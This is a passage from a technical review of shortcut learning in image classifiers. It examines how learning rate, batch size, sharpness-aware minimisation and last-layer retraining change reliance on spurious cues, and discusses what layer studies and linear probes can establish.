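The experiments used ten-colour Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of dominoes, and Double MNIST, a new dataset whose images each contain two digits. The left digit defines the label, and the brighter right digit is a cue that matches the label in 97.5% of training images. The networks trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, in batches of 100 and without weight decay, until they classified every training image correctly. The networks with low learning rates therefore fitted the bias-conflicting images too, presumably by memorising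 many of them.

The main charts in the paper rescale each curve to its own range, which hides the size of the effect. The supplement gives the lowest and highest accuracy that each network reached across the learning rates, with cue and label unrelated in the test images:

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | Dominoes | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% | 35.2–35.4% | 46.9–51.9% |
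| Convolutional | 88.2–91.5% | 84.0–94.6% | 24.5–41.7% | 43.6–48.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% | 26.2–47.5% | 35.2–47.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% | 23.3–34.4% | 36.3–45.5% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% | 24.9–33.5% | 37.8–47.2% |

A network that used only the cue would score 10% on these tests. The largest range is 54 points, for the ResNet-50 on Double MNIST, while the fully connected network's score on dominoes hardly changed with the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. That fits the two MNIST datasets, but on dominoes and Corrupted CIFAR-10 the ResNet-18 has a wider range than the two larger ResNets. The tested rates also differ between rows. On dominoes, for example, the ResNet-18 was trained at rates from 0.001 to 0.25 and the ResNet-50 only from 0.005 to 0.1.

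The learning rate also matters with optimisers other than plain SGD. A ResNet-50 trained on Colored MNIST with PSGD, a variant of SGD that rescales the gradients, scored from 24.2% to 93.1% depending on the learning rate, and experiments with Adam showed the same trend. This adds to the doubt about the dominoes comparison of SGD and Adam, which used a single learning rate for each. The range was narrower for a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

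### Confident mistakes on conflicting images

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to the size of the network's outputs. Early in training, the network relies on the cue, so it classifies the aligned images correctly and the conflicting ones wrongly. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so its wrong predictions become very confident. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the few conflicting images then dominate the loss.

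Take a batch of 98 aligned and 2 conflicting images, and a two-class network that follows the cue on all of them. Let the margin be $k$ on aligned images and $-k$ on conflicting ones, where $k$ is the output scale. With the logistic loss, the conflicting images' share of the total is

$$\frac{2\ln(1+e^{k})}{98\ln(1+e^{-k}) + 2\ln(1+e^{k})}$$

| Output scale $k$ | Loss per aligned image | Loss per conflicting image | Conflicting share of loss | Conflicting share of gradient |
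|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 56% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 94% | 75% |

The network makes the same predictions in every row. The last column adds up the sizes of the gradients with respect to the outputs. This sum matters more than the loss because gradients determine how the weights move. It rises more slowly than the loss, but at scale 5 the two conflicting images still contribute more to it than the other 98 combined. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of conflicting to aligned loss grows roughly like $k e^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is the margin on aligned images before scaling.

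The example also shows why step size could matter. The aligned images push the weight on the cue up and the conflicting ones push it down, and these pushes cancel when the scale is $k = \ln 49 \approx 3.9$. Very small steps would raise $k$ to that value and stop there. A large step can overshoot it, and the conflicting images then push the weight back down.

At the balance point, however, the conflicting images already supply 80% of the loss, so a high share does not require a large learning rate. This is consistent with the measurements of Barsbey and colleagues, who recorded the highest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting images in each run. For the ResNet-50 on Colored MNIST, this maximum varied only from roughly 85% to 95% across learning rates, while accuracy varied by 31 points. The maximum and accuracy rose closely together on every dataset they report, but accuracy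 would also rise with any other quantity that increases steadily with the learning rate.

Measurements of individual filters and neurons give more direct evidence. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST at a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the filters that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did so at the end of training. Filters that responded more to colour often came to respond more to the digit. In a fully connected network, a neuron's reliance on colour built up over several steps and then dropped after one large update. Barsbey and colleagues presume that conflicting images caused such updates, but they did not test this by removing the images.

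The benefit also seems to arise early in training. A ResNet-18 kept almost the full benefit when its learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 after about 1,000 steps, or roughly two passes through the data.

If this explanation is right, a high learning rate works similarly to Learning from Failure, the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, which gives more weight to conflicting images. It would also share that method's limits, since it needs some conflicting images and could give more weight to mislabelled ones.

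Puli and colleagues suggested another reason for the benefit of high learning rates: large steps keep a network from getting close to the maximum-margin solution. They reported that the average losses on aligned and conflicting images were more alike at high rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on Double MNIST, where the aligned loss was about 1% of the conflicting loss at a low rate and less than 0.001% at a high one. On Colored MNIST, the ratio was almost the same at both rates, so neither pattern looks general.

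### Backgrounds in ordinary CIFAR-10

Barsbey and colleagues then asked whether high learning rates also reduce reliance on naturally occurring cues. They trained ResNet-18s on unaltered CIFAR-10 and used attribution maps to estimate which pixels each network relied on. Test accuracy rose from roughly 60% to 75% as the learning rate increased.

Their main method, integrated gradients, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, such as an all-black one. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps and measures how strongly the network's output $f$ responds to each pixel along the way:

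$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Barsbey and colleagues used a segmentation network to separate each object from its background, then computed the share of the attribution that fell on the background. They also measured how widely the attribution was spread over the image, expecting it to be more dispersed for a network that used texture or background than for one that used the object's outline. Both measures fell as the learning rate rose. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

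These maps are weaker evidence than the planted-cue experiments. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is zero for black pixels, so a black background gets no attribution however much it affects the answer. A second attribution method gave similar maps, but nobody replaced the backgrounds to see whether the networks' answers changed. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that attribution is unreliable where core and spurious features overlap, as they do when the cue is an animal's colour or texture. The measured background share also depends on the segmentation, which is imprecise in images this small.

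Barsbey and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two learning rates. For the paper's example pictures, they chose test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly. The maps therefore compare networks that mostly recognised the object with networks that mostly didn't, and a network may respond more to an object's surroundings simply because it can't recognise the object.

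It is also unclear whether the high-rate networks were more accurate because they used the background less. The CIFAR-10 test images come from the same source as the training images, so a typical background is still a useful clue. Ignoring it would help mainly on unusual images, such as a ship on land. Swapping backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did with ImageNet photographs, would test the claim directly if the high-rate and low-rate networks had similar accuracy on the original images.

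### A penalty on disagreement between batches

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, offer a different explanation, in which batch size matters as well as the learning rate. They build on a result by Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, who proved that SGD with small but finite steps behaves, on average, as if it were minimising a slightly different loss. If the training set is divided into $m$ batches with losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$, and $L$ is their average, this modified loss is

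$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left\|\nabla L_k(w)\right\|^2$$

The added term is called implicit regularisation, because nobody writes it into the training objective. It consists of two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left\|\nabla L_k\right\|^2 = \left\|\nabla L\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left\|\nabla L_k - \nabla L\right\|^2$$

The first part of the penalty is the squared gradient of the whole training set, which full-batch gradient descent also penalises. The second part, which only SGD has, measures how much the gradient varies between batches. It varies more when batches are small because each gradient is averaged over fewer images. For small batches, the strength of this second part is proportional to $\eta/b$, the learning rate divided by the batch size.

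A network that relies on a cue produces this kind of disagreement between batches. Suppose 2% of the training images conflict with the cue and the output scale is at the balance point of 3.9. Each aligned image then contributes a gradient of −0.02 to the weight on the cue, and each conflicting image contributes +0.98. These contributions cancel over the whole training set, so the penalty on this weight's gradient is zero in full-batch descent. The squared gradient averages about 0.002 in random batches of 10 and about 0.0002 in batches of 100. If the network instead used the core feature with the same confidence, every image's gradient would be 0.02 in size, and the gradients of different batches would be nearly equal.

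*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, gives a more informal explanation using a dataset in which the only animals photographed in snow are some of the huskies. A batch without a snowy husky does not reinforce the link between "dog" and "snow", and with a large enough learning rate, each such batch moves the weights away from that link. This explanation might apply to rare cues, but in Colored MNIST every batch contains dozens of images that reinforce the link between colour and label.

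Mirzaie and colleagues prove their main result for a linear model with exponential loss, $e^{-y f(x)}$. Each example has two inputs, as in Puli and colleagues' synthetic data but without the noise. The first input equals the label $y$. The second is $Bz$, where the cue $z$ disagrees with the label in a share $\lambda$ of examples and $B > 1$ makes the cue larger. Paper Notes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, a machine-written summary of their paper, gives the theorems and the experimental figures.

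If $\lambda$ is below one third and $B$ and the number of examples are large enough, the implicit penalty of full-batch descent raises the weight on the cue by at least an amount proportional to $\eta\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$. With SGD, the change in that weight is at most approximately

$$\left(C_1 - C_2\,\frac{B}{b}\right)\eta\,\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are positive constants. When the batch size $b$ is small compared with $B$, the bracket is negative and SGD relies less on the cue. A higher learning rate then strengthens the reduction, while under full-batch descent it makes the reliance on the cue worse. The theorem doesn't say which batch size is small enough for a real network.

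Paper Notes also gives a batch-size limit proportional to $B/(\lambda(1-\lambda))$, below which SGD is certain to help, and concludes that stronger cues require smaller batches. The formula implies the opposite, since the limit rises when $B$ grows or conflicting examples become rarer. The limit is therefore a poor basis for practical advice.

Two workshop papers from 2025 address some of the same questions. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* uses the same kind of simplified data and finds that small batches speed up learning of the core feature. *The Silent Helper* reports that stronger implicit regularisation raises worst-group accuracy in deep networks, and that better overall accuracy does not fully explain this gain.

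### What batch size did in trained networks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in Mirzaie and colleagues' experiments, where 5% of the training images were conflicting. For each batch size, they tried six learning rates and reported the one with the highest worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Batches of 8 | Batches of 16 | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
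| Colored MNIST | 67.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| Dominoes | 59.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Waterbirds | 79.7% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| CelebA | 46.0% | 51.9% | 45.3% | 40.5% | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with a cue | 80.1% | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 77.9% |

A batch size of 8 or 16 always gave the best result. The gains were large on dominoes and Waterbirds and small on Colored MNIST. CelebA showed no clear trend, since batches of 256 did almost as well as batches of 8.

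If only $\eta/b$ mattered, larger batches should have matched smaller ones at proportionally higher learning rates. The gap may remain because such rates were outside the tested range or made training unstable, or because batch size has a separate effect. If all networks trained for the same number of epochs, those with batches of 8 took 32 times as many steps as those with batches of 256, which could explain part of the difference.

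Overall accuracy changed much less than worst-group accuracy. On a set of online comments, with the learning rate fixed, reducing the batch size from 128 to 8 raised worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 60.7%, while average accuracy stayed at about 92%. Worst-group accuracy rose with the learning rate only up to a point, after which training became unstable and both kinds of accuracy fell. Barsbey and colleagues left out learning rates at which any run diverged or lost too much accuracy, so their results show this decline less clearly.

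However, SGD's randomness does not guarantee robustness. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that SGD learns a shortcut first in their XOR data. This doesn't contradict Mirzaie and colleagues, who claim only that SGD relies less on the cue than full-batch descent does. The larger XOR simulations used a learning rate of 0.01 with batches of 5,000, so $\eta/b$ was only 0.000002, whereas it ranged from 0.00001 to 0.0025 for Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. The ratios aren't strictly comparable between such different models, but the simulations provide little evidence about small batches.

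### Separating the two explanations

In both accounts, the conflicting images limit how far the network relies on the cue. A high learning rate changes the output scale in Barsbey and colleagues' account, and the strength of the penalty on disagreement between batches in Mirzaie and colleagues' account. The 98-to-2 example shows that these effects are distinct. Raising the output scale from 1 to 5 increases the conflicting images' share of the loss from 8% to 94%, but the variance of the gradient on the cue's weight is the same at every scale, because the gradients from an aligned and a conflicting image always differ by exactly 1.

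Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings of a ResNet-18, which gives some indirect evidence. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy for each setting.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2% | 88.1–96.4% | 24.3–47.5% |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3% | 85.4–96.6% | 26.0–46.2% |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2% | 85.6–95.7% | 25.9–46.4% |
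| Weight decay | 71.7–89.7% | 86.8–97.1% | 24.2–47.1% |
| Weight decay at a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3% | 96.7–97.8% | 46.9–48.3% |

The supplement lists batch size as a fraction from 0.01 to 0.33, presumably one divided by the batch size, which would mean batches of 100 down to 3. The lowest scores for batch size and momentum are close to those of the ResNet-18 at a learning rate of 0.001, so the researchers probably started from that rate. Shrinking the batches from 100 to 3 then multiplies $\eta/b$ by 33, and it improved accuracy almost as much as raising the learning rate did. Momentum of 0.99 makes steps in a steady direction about 100 times as large, and it improved accuracy by a similar amount.

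Mirzaie and colleagues' theory predicts the batch-size result. Batch size doesn't appear in Barsbey and colleagues' proof, but their explanation could account for the result, since a single conflicting image supplies most of the loss in a batch of three. The effect of weight decay is harder to explain by growing outputs, because weight decay keeps the weights small. One possible explanation is that ResNets normalise the values between layers, so smaller weights make each step larger relative to the weights.

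A direct test would vary batch randomness and output scale separately. One experiment would train ResNets on Colored MNIST with full-batch gradient descent at several learning rates, until they fit every image. If output scale is the cause, as Barsbey and colleagues propose, higher rates should still help, since outputs can grow without random batches. If the cause is disagreement between batches, as Mirzaie and colleagues propose, higher rates should bring no benefit or do harm. A second experiment would keep small batches and high rates but fix the output scale, for example by dividing each image's scores by their overall size. The benefit should then disappear if output scale is the cause and largely remain if disagreement between batches is.

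It would also help to add the penalty to the loss explicitly while training at a low learning rate, then measure accuracy on images with a misleading cue. Smith and colleagues trained this way and found that it can raise ordinary test accuracy, but the measurement on misleading cues remains to be done. Mirzaie and colleagues report that a lower measured penalty went with higher worst-group accuracy on five datasets, but this is again a correlation.

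### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, changes the point at which the optimiser computes the gradient. Its inventors wanted networks to end up in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, because many researchers believe that such networks do better on new data. SAM first takes a step of fixed length $\rho$ uphill, in the direction that raises the batch's loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

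$$\tilde{w} = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\left\|\nabla L(w)\right\|} \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde{w})$$

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM also makes a network learn easy and hard features more evenly, whether or not flatness matters. They trained networks with SGD and with SAM, tuning the learning rate for both, and measured how accurately each feature could be decoded. The table gives the corresponding error rates, so lower is better.

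| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Dominoes | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Clothing and digits | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM reduced the error on the hard feature in all four datasets, though on Waterbirds the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Springer and colleagues call a feature easy if the network trained with SGD encodes it with less error. By that definition, the bird is the easy feature in Waterbirds and the background is the hard one, probably because the ResNet-18 had already trained on ImageNet. Learning the background better therefore does not help a network classify birds.

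To find out how SAM does this, Springer and colleagues built a small network with separate outputs for an easy and a hard feature, and applied the uphill step only to the last layer. Suppose that layer multiplies the easy feature by 2 and the hard one by 1. The easy feature accounts for most of the correct answers, so the uphill step mainly reduces its weight. With $\rho = 1$, both weights end up at about 1. The earlier layers receive their gradients through these weights, so the gradients for the two features are scaled about equally, whereas SGD would scale the easy feature's gradient by twice as much.

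The uphill step also changes how much each image contributes to the weight update. Let each feature output +1 when it points to the correct class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The figures below give the size of the logistic gradient for one image.

| Image | SGD, weights 2 and 1 | SAM, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Easy right, hard wrong | 0.27 | 0.50 |
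| Easy wrong, hard right | 0.73 | 0.50 |

SAM gives more weight to images that the network classifies correctly using the easy feature but would misclassify using the hard one, so the network keeps learning the hard feature from them. Springer and colleagues simulated the changes in feature weights and image weights separately. Each improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and together they matched the simplified SAM.

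If the easy feature is a spurious cue, the last row describes a bias-conflicting image, and SAM gives it less weight than SGD does. In Barsbey and colleagues' explanation of high learning rates, conflicting images must instead gain weight. SAM could therefore help even without conflicting images, as it did on these dominoes, where the digit and photograph always agreed in training. But it may not discourage reliance on the cue as strongly when such images exist.

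Barsbey and colleagues compared high learning rates with adaptive SAM, a version that adjusts the uphill step to the size of each weight. For the ResNet-18, the best adaptive SAM setting reached 91.0% on Colored MNIST and 95.8% on Double MNIST, both within about a percentage point of the results with the best learning rate. On dominoes it reached 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for the best learning rate. The lowest scores in the adaptive SAM runs suggest that those runs used a low learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how SAM would affect accuracy at a high one.

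## What a network still encodes when it follows a shortcut

A network that follows a cue may not have learned the core feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight. The difference matters because a new last layer can help only if the earlier layers encode the core feature. Experiments on dominoes support both possibilities. Networks ignored the photograph completely when the digit always matched the label. But when the digit was 95% reliable, Vasudeva and colleagues could decode the photograph fairly well from networks that hardly used it.

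### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned decoding into a remedy, which they call deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary training set. This step needs no information about the cue.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others. Run a second, smaller set of images through the frozen layers and store the list of values $z$ that they produce for each image.
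3. Balance the second set by keeping every image from its smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to the stored values.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, average the weights, and test the network on new images.

For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the fourth step is a logistic regression that looks for weights $v$ minimising

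$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i v^\top z_i}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |v_j|$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the balanced set is small compared with the number of values in $z$.

Suppose the frozen layers produce only two values, one for the cue and one for the core feature, each +1 or −1. The old last layer computes three times the cue plus one times the core feature, so the cue determines the predicted class whenever the two conflict. In the balanced set, the cue matches the label in only half the images, so a new last layer trained on that set gives the cue a weight of about zero and classifies every image by the core feature.

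The new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, which needs a cue label for every training image, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the cue's reliability in a version of Colored MNIST with five classes of two digits each and five colours. The table gives worst-group accuracies for a small convolutional network.

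| Colour matches the class | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Even the networks that scored 0% had encoded a good deal about the digits. But the retraining images came from the same balanced distribution in every row, so the drop from 93.8% to 77.3% means the earlier layers encoded shape less well as colour became more reliable.

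### What the network could already do

High decoded accuracy does not prove that the network learned the core feature from the skewed data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with dominoes, using networks trained only on the digit half. A new last layer could still separate classes in the half these networks had never seen, with 92.5% accuracy for handwritten 7s and 9s and 92.1% for coats and dresses. Detectors for the strokes of a 0 or a 1 apparently work on many other shapes. For automobiles and trucks, accuracy was 61.4%, so decoded accuracy on the original dominoes should be compared with about 61% instead of 50%.

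When the digit was perfectly reliable, networks trained on whole dominoes had about the same decoding accuracy on the photographs as this baseline. Shah and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the earlier layers too, which had learned little about the photographs beyond what digit detectors provide. When the digit was 99% or 95% reliable, decoding accuracy came close to that of a network trained on the photographs alone.

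Kirichenko and colleagues' decoded accuracy is much higher than the 60% that Vasudeva and colleagues obtained from a ResNet-18 trained with SGD at 99% reliability. Kirichenko and colleagues also used SGD, but with a smaller ResNet and an initial learning rate ten times as high. Vasudeva and colleagues' lower learning rate may therefore have contributed to SGD's poor decoded accuracy in the comparison with Adam.

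Pretraining also affects how well retraining the last layer works. On Waterbirds, a new last layer on a network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group, so most of the 92.9% reached by the network also trained on Waterbirds did not depend on what it learned from that dataset. A network trained on Waterbirds from random weights reached only 53.9% after retraining. On CelebA, the network trained from random weights did better, reaching 85.0% after retraining compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone. That network had learned about hair colour from the skewed data, although it scored just 39.8% in its worst group before retraining.

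### The cost of balanced data

Balancing the second dataset requires knowing the cue, labeling it in each image and finding enough examples of the rare combinations. LaBonte and others reported in 2023 that retraining helped even on held-out images as skewed as the training set, which would have made most of this work unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain to better balance in the held-out set. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

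Some methods improve the balance without cue labels by giving more weight to images that the first network classifies poorly. Hill and colleagues analyse one that makes the weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p = 0.1$ gets about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.9$. Like the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, this method depends on the network's mistakes being a good guide to which images conflict with the cue.

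Balanced data can also contain a new cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin. To fill the empty group, they digitally added patches to some malignant images.

| Group | Ordinary training | New last layer |
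|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Among lesions without a patch, retraining raised accuracy on malignant ones by 21 points and lowered it on benign ones by 17. After retraining, accuracy in both classes was higher on lesions with a patch than on those without. This would be unexpected if the network ignored patches or treated every patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The new layer may have learned to tell added patches from real ones, since every added patch in the retraining data was on a malignant lesion.

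Le and colleagues also looked at single neurons in the frozen layers. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, but others responded to the lesion unless a patch was present, in which case they responded to the patch instead. A last layer can only reweight such a neuron as a whole, so it can't keep the lesion signal and discard the patch. The evidence is activation maps for selected images, so it doesn't show how common these mixed neurons are.

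Retraining only the last layer has a limited effect on some biases, such as reliance on texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of pictures with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, this share rose to 34.0%, but a network trained on those pictures from the start reached 81.4%.

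### Training some layers on clean data

Tsoy and Konstantinov (*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, 2025) trained some layers of a network on skewed data and the others on clean data to locate shortcuts within it. For CIFAR-10, they blended a small MNIST digit into the upper left corner of each photograph. The digit was random in the clean data. In the skewed data, they replaced the random digit with the one assigned to the object's class in either 15/16 or 127/128 of the images. They also used the Waterbirds and CelebA datasets.

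The researchers divided each of four networks into six blocks, from the first layer to the last. The networks were a ResNet-18, VGG-11 (an older convolutional network without a ResNet's added paths), a vision transformer and a newer convolutional network. The researchers trained each hybrid network alongside an ordinary one. At each step, the ordinary network trained on a clean batch and the hybrid on the skewed version of the same batch, and then they copied the ordinary network's early blocks into the hybrid. The hybrid's later blocks trained only on skewed images but could adapt gradually to the copied blocks. Other hybrids combined early blocks trained on skewed images with later blocks trained on clean ones.

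Let $e(a,b)$ be the error on clean test images when the early blocks come from training on data $a$ and the later blocks from training on data $b$, with $s$ for skewed and $c$ for clean. The two measures are

$$\text{spurious feature encoding} = e(s,s) - e(c,s)$$

$$\text{core feature forgetting} = e(s,c) - e(c,c)$$

Encoding is the error that disappears when the early blocks train on clean images while the later blocks still train on skewed ones. Forgetting is the error that remains from training the early blocks on skewed images when the later blocks train on clean ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided both by the total damage, $e(s,s) - e(c,c)$, and moved the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time to find each block's share. The table gives these shares for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with AdamW on the strong, 99% reliable watermark.

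| Block | Encoding, ResNet-18 | Encoding, VGG-11 | Forgetting, ResNet-18 | Forgetting, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 2.4% | −0.5% | 0.2% | −0.1% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 17.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 72.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 9.1% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| 6 (last layer) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 75.7% |

The earlier blocks mostly add the cue, and the later ones mostly lose the core feature. "Earlier" is relative, since the largest share of encoding is in the fourth block here and in the fifth on CelebA.

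No single block of the ResNet-18 contains the shortcut. Replacing one block of the skewed network with the same block from the clean network removed at most 66% of the extra error. Putting one block from the skewed network into the clean network caused at most 5% of the extra error. The single-block shares add up to 144% in the first test and 11% in the second, rather than 100%, so the blocks' effects depend on each other.

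Where encoding occurred depended mainly on the dataset and the architecture, while where forgetting occurred depended mainly on how often the cue appeared and on the optimiser. Tsoy and Konstantinov state in their introduction that, in pretrained networks, the first pair of factors explains 87.0% of the variance and the second 62.3%, but they report 83.8% and 57.0% in their results section. The optimiser alone explained 33.5% of the variance in forgetting. In the vision transformer, for example, AdamW spread forgetting over more layers than SGD did.

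These figures show where the damage occurs but do not measure its size. In networks trained from random weights, as in most experiments on altered CIFAR-10 images, the optimiser explained only 2.1% of the variance in forgetting. The dataset and architecture also mattered most in these networks.

### How much of the core feature survives

Last-layer retraining suggests that the core feature survives, whereas the layer study describes the later layers as forgetting it. Much of this conflict comes from the word "forgetting". Training only the last layer on clean images removes 76% of the extra error, so the earlier blocks must still encode the information needed to avoid those errors, even though the network does not use it.

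The remaining quarter is a real loss, at least for a linear last layer. The approximate accuracies in the last column below are calculated from the shares and the measured error rates, for the same watermark and optimiser.

| Network | Clean training | Skewed training | Skewed, with a clean last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 96% | 75% | 91% |
| ResNet-18, random start | 93% | 52% | 82% |
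| VGG-11, pretrained | 93% | 48% | 82% |
| VGG-11, random start | 93% | 43% | 80% |

The decoded accuracy of 82% is 30 points above 52% but 11 points below what clean training achieves. Each description is therefore right about part of the damage. The retrained networks in the Colored MNIST experiment also recover much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

Earlier layers still hold some of the information that cannot be recovered from the last layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear classifiers to each layer of frozen networks, using plenty of images from the changed distribution. On Colored MNIST, the best earlier layer of a ResNet scored 16.8 points higher than the final features. Non-linear classifiers gave similar results, so the final features had probably lost information rather than just storing it in a form that is harder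 for a linear classifier to use. On Waterbirds, the last two sets of features performed almost equally, at 94.0% and 93.9%.

In the layer study, training the ResNet-18's last two blocks on clean data removed about 95% of the extra error, compared with 76% for the last layer alone. But this used as many clean images as ordinary training. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a network on the small balanced set from Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% if they retrained only the last layer, 90.7% with the last block, and 35.6% with all layers. Recovering the core feature from earlier layers therefore seems to require much more balanced data.

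### What a linear probe can establish

A probe is a classifier trained on a frozen network's internal values, and last-layer retraining uses a linear one. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes became easier to separate with each layer. Uselis and Oh showed experimentally that this does not always hold when a cue changes, so a probe's result applies only to the layer and test images used.

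If a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the layer's values predicts the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the network may not use this information, which can be left over from earlier processing. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network learned the feature from the skewed training set. Showing that requires comparison with a baseline, such as the network trained only on digits or the one trained only on ImageNet.

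A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also points out. For example, suppose a layer produced the two values that define the label in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR data. No weighted sum of them would separate the classes, but a probe with a hidden layer could learn the rule.

More flexible probes have the opposite weakness, because they can learn the task themselves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a positive result may then reflect the probe's power more than what the layer encodes. A probe as large as the original network could learn to recognise objects from raw pixels, which contain all the information but make very little of it explicit.

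Probes also can't discover an unknown cue, because the experimenter has to choose and label the feature first. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this limitation. To show that the network uses a feature, the experimenter still has to change that feature in the images, as Shah and colleagues do in their shuffling test.
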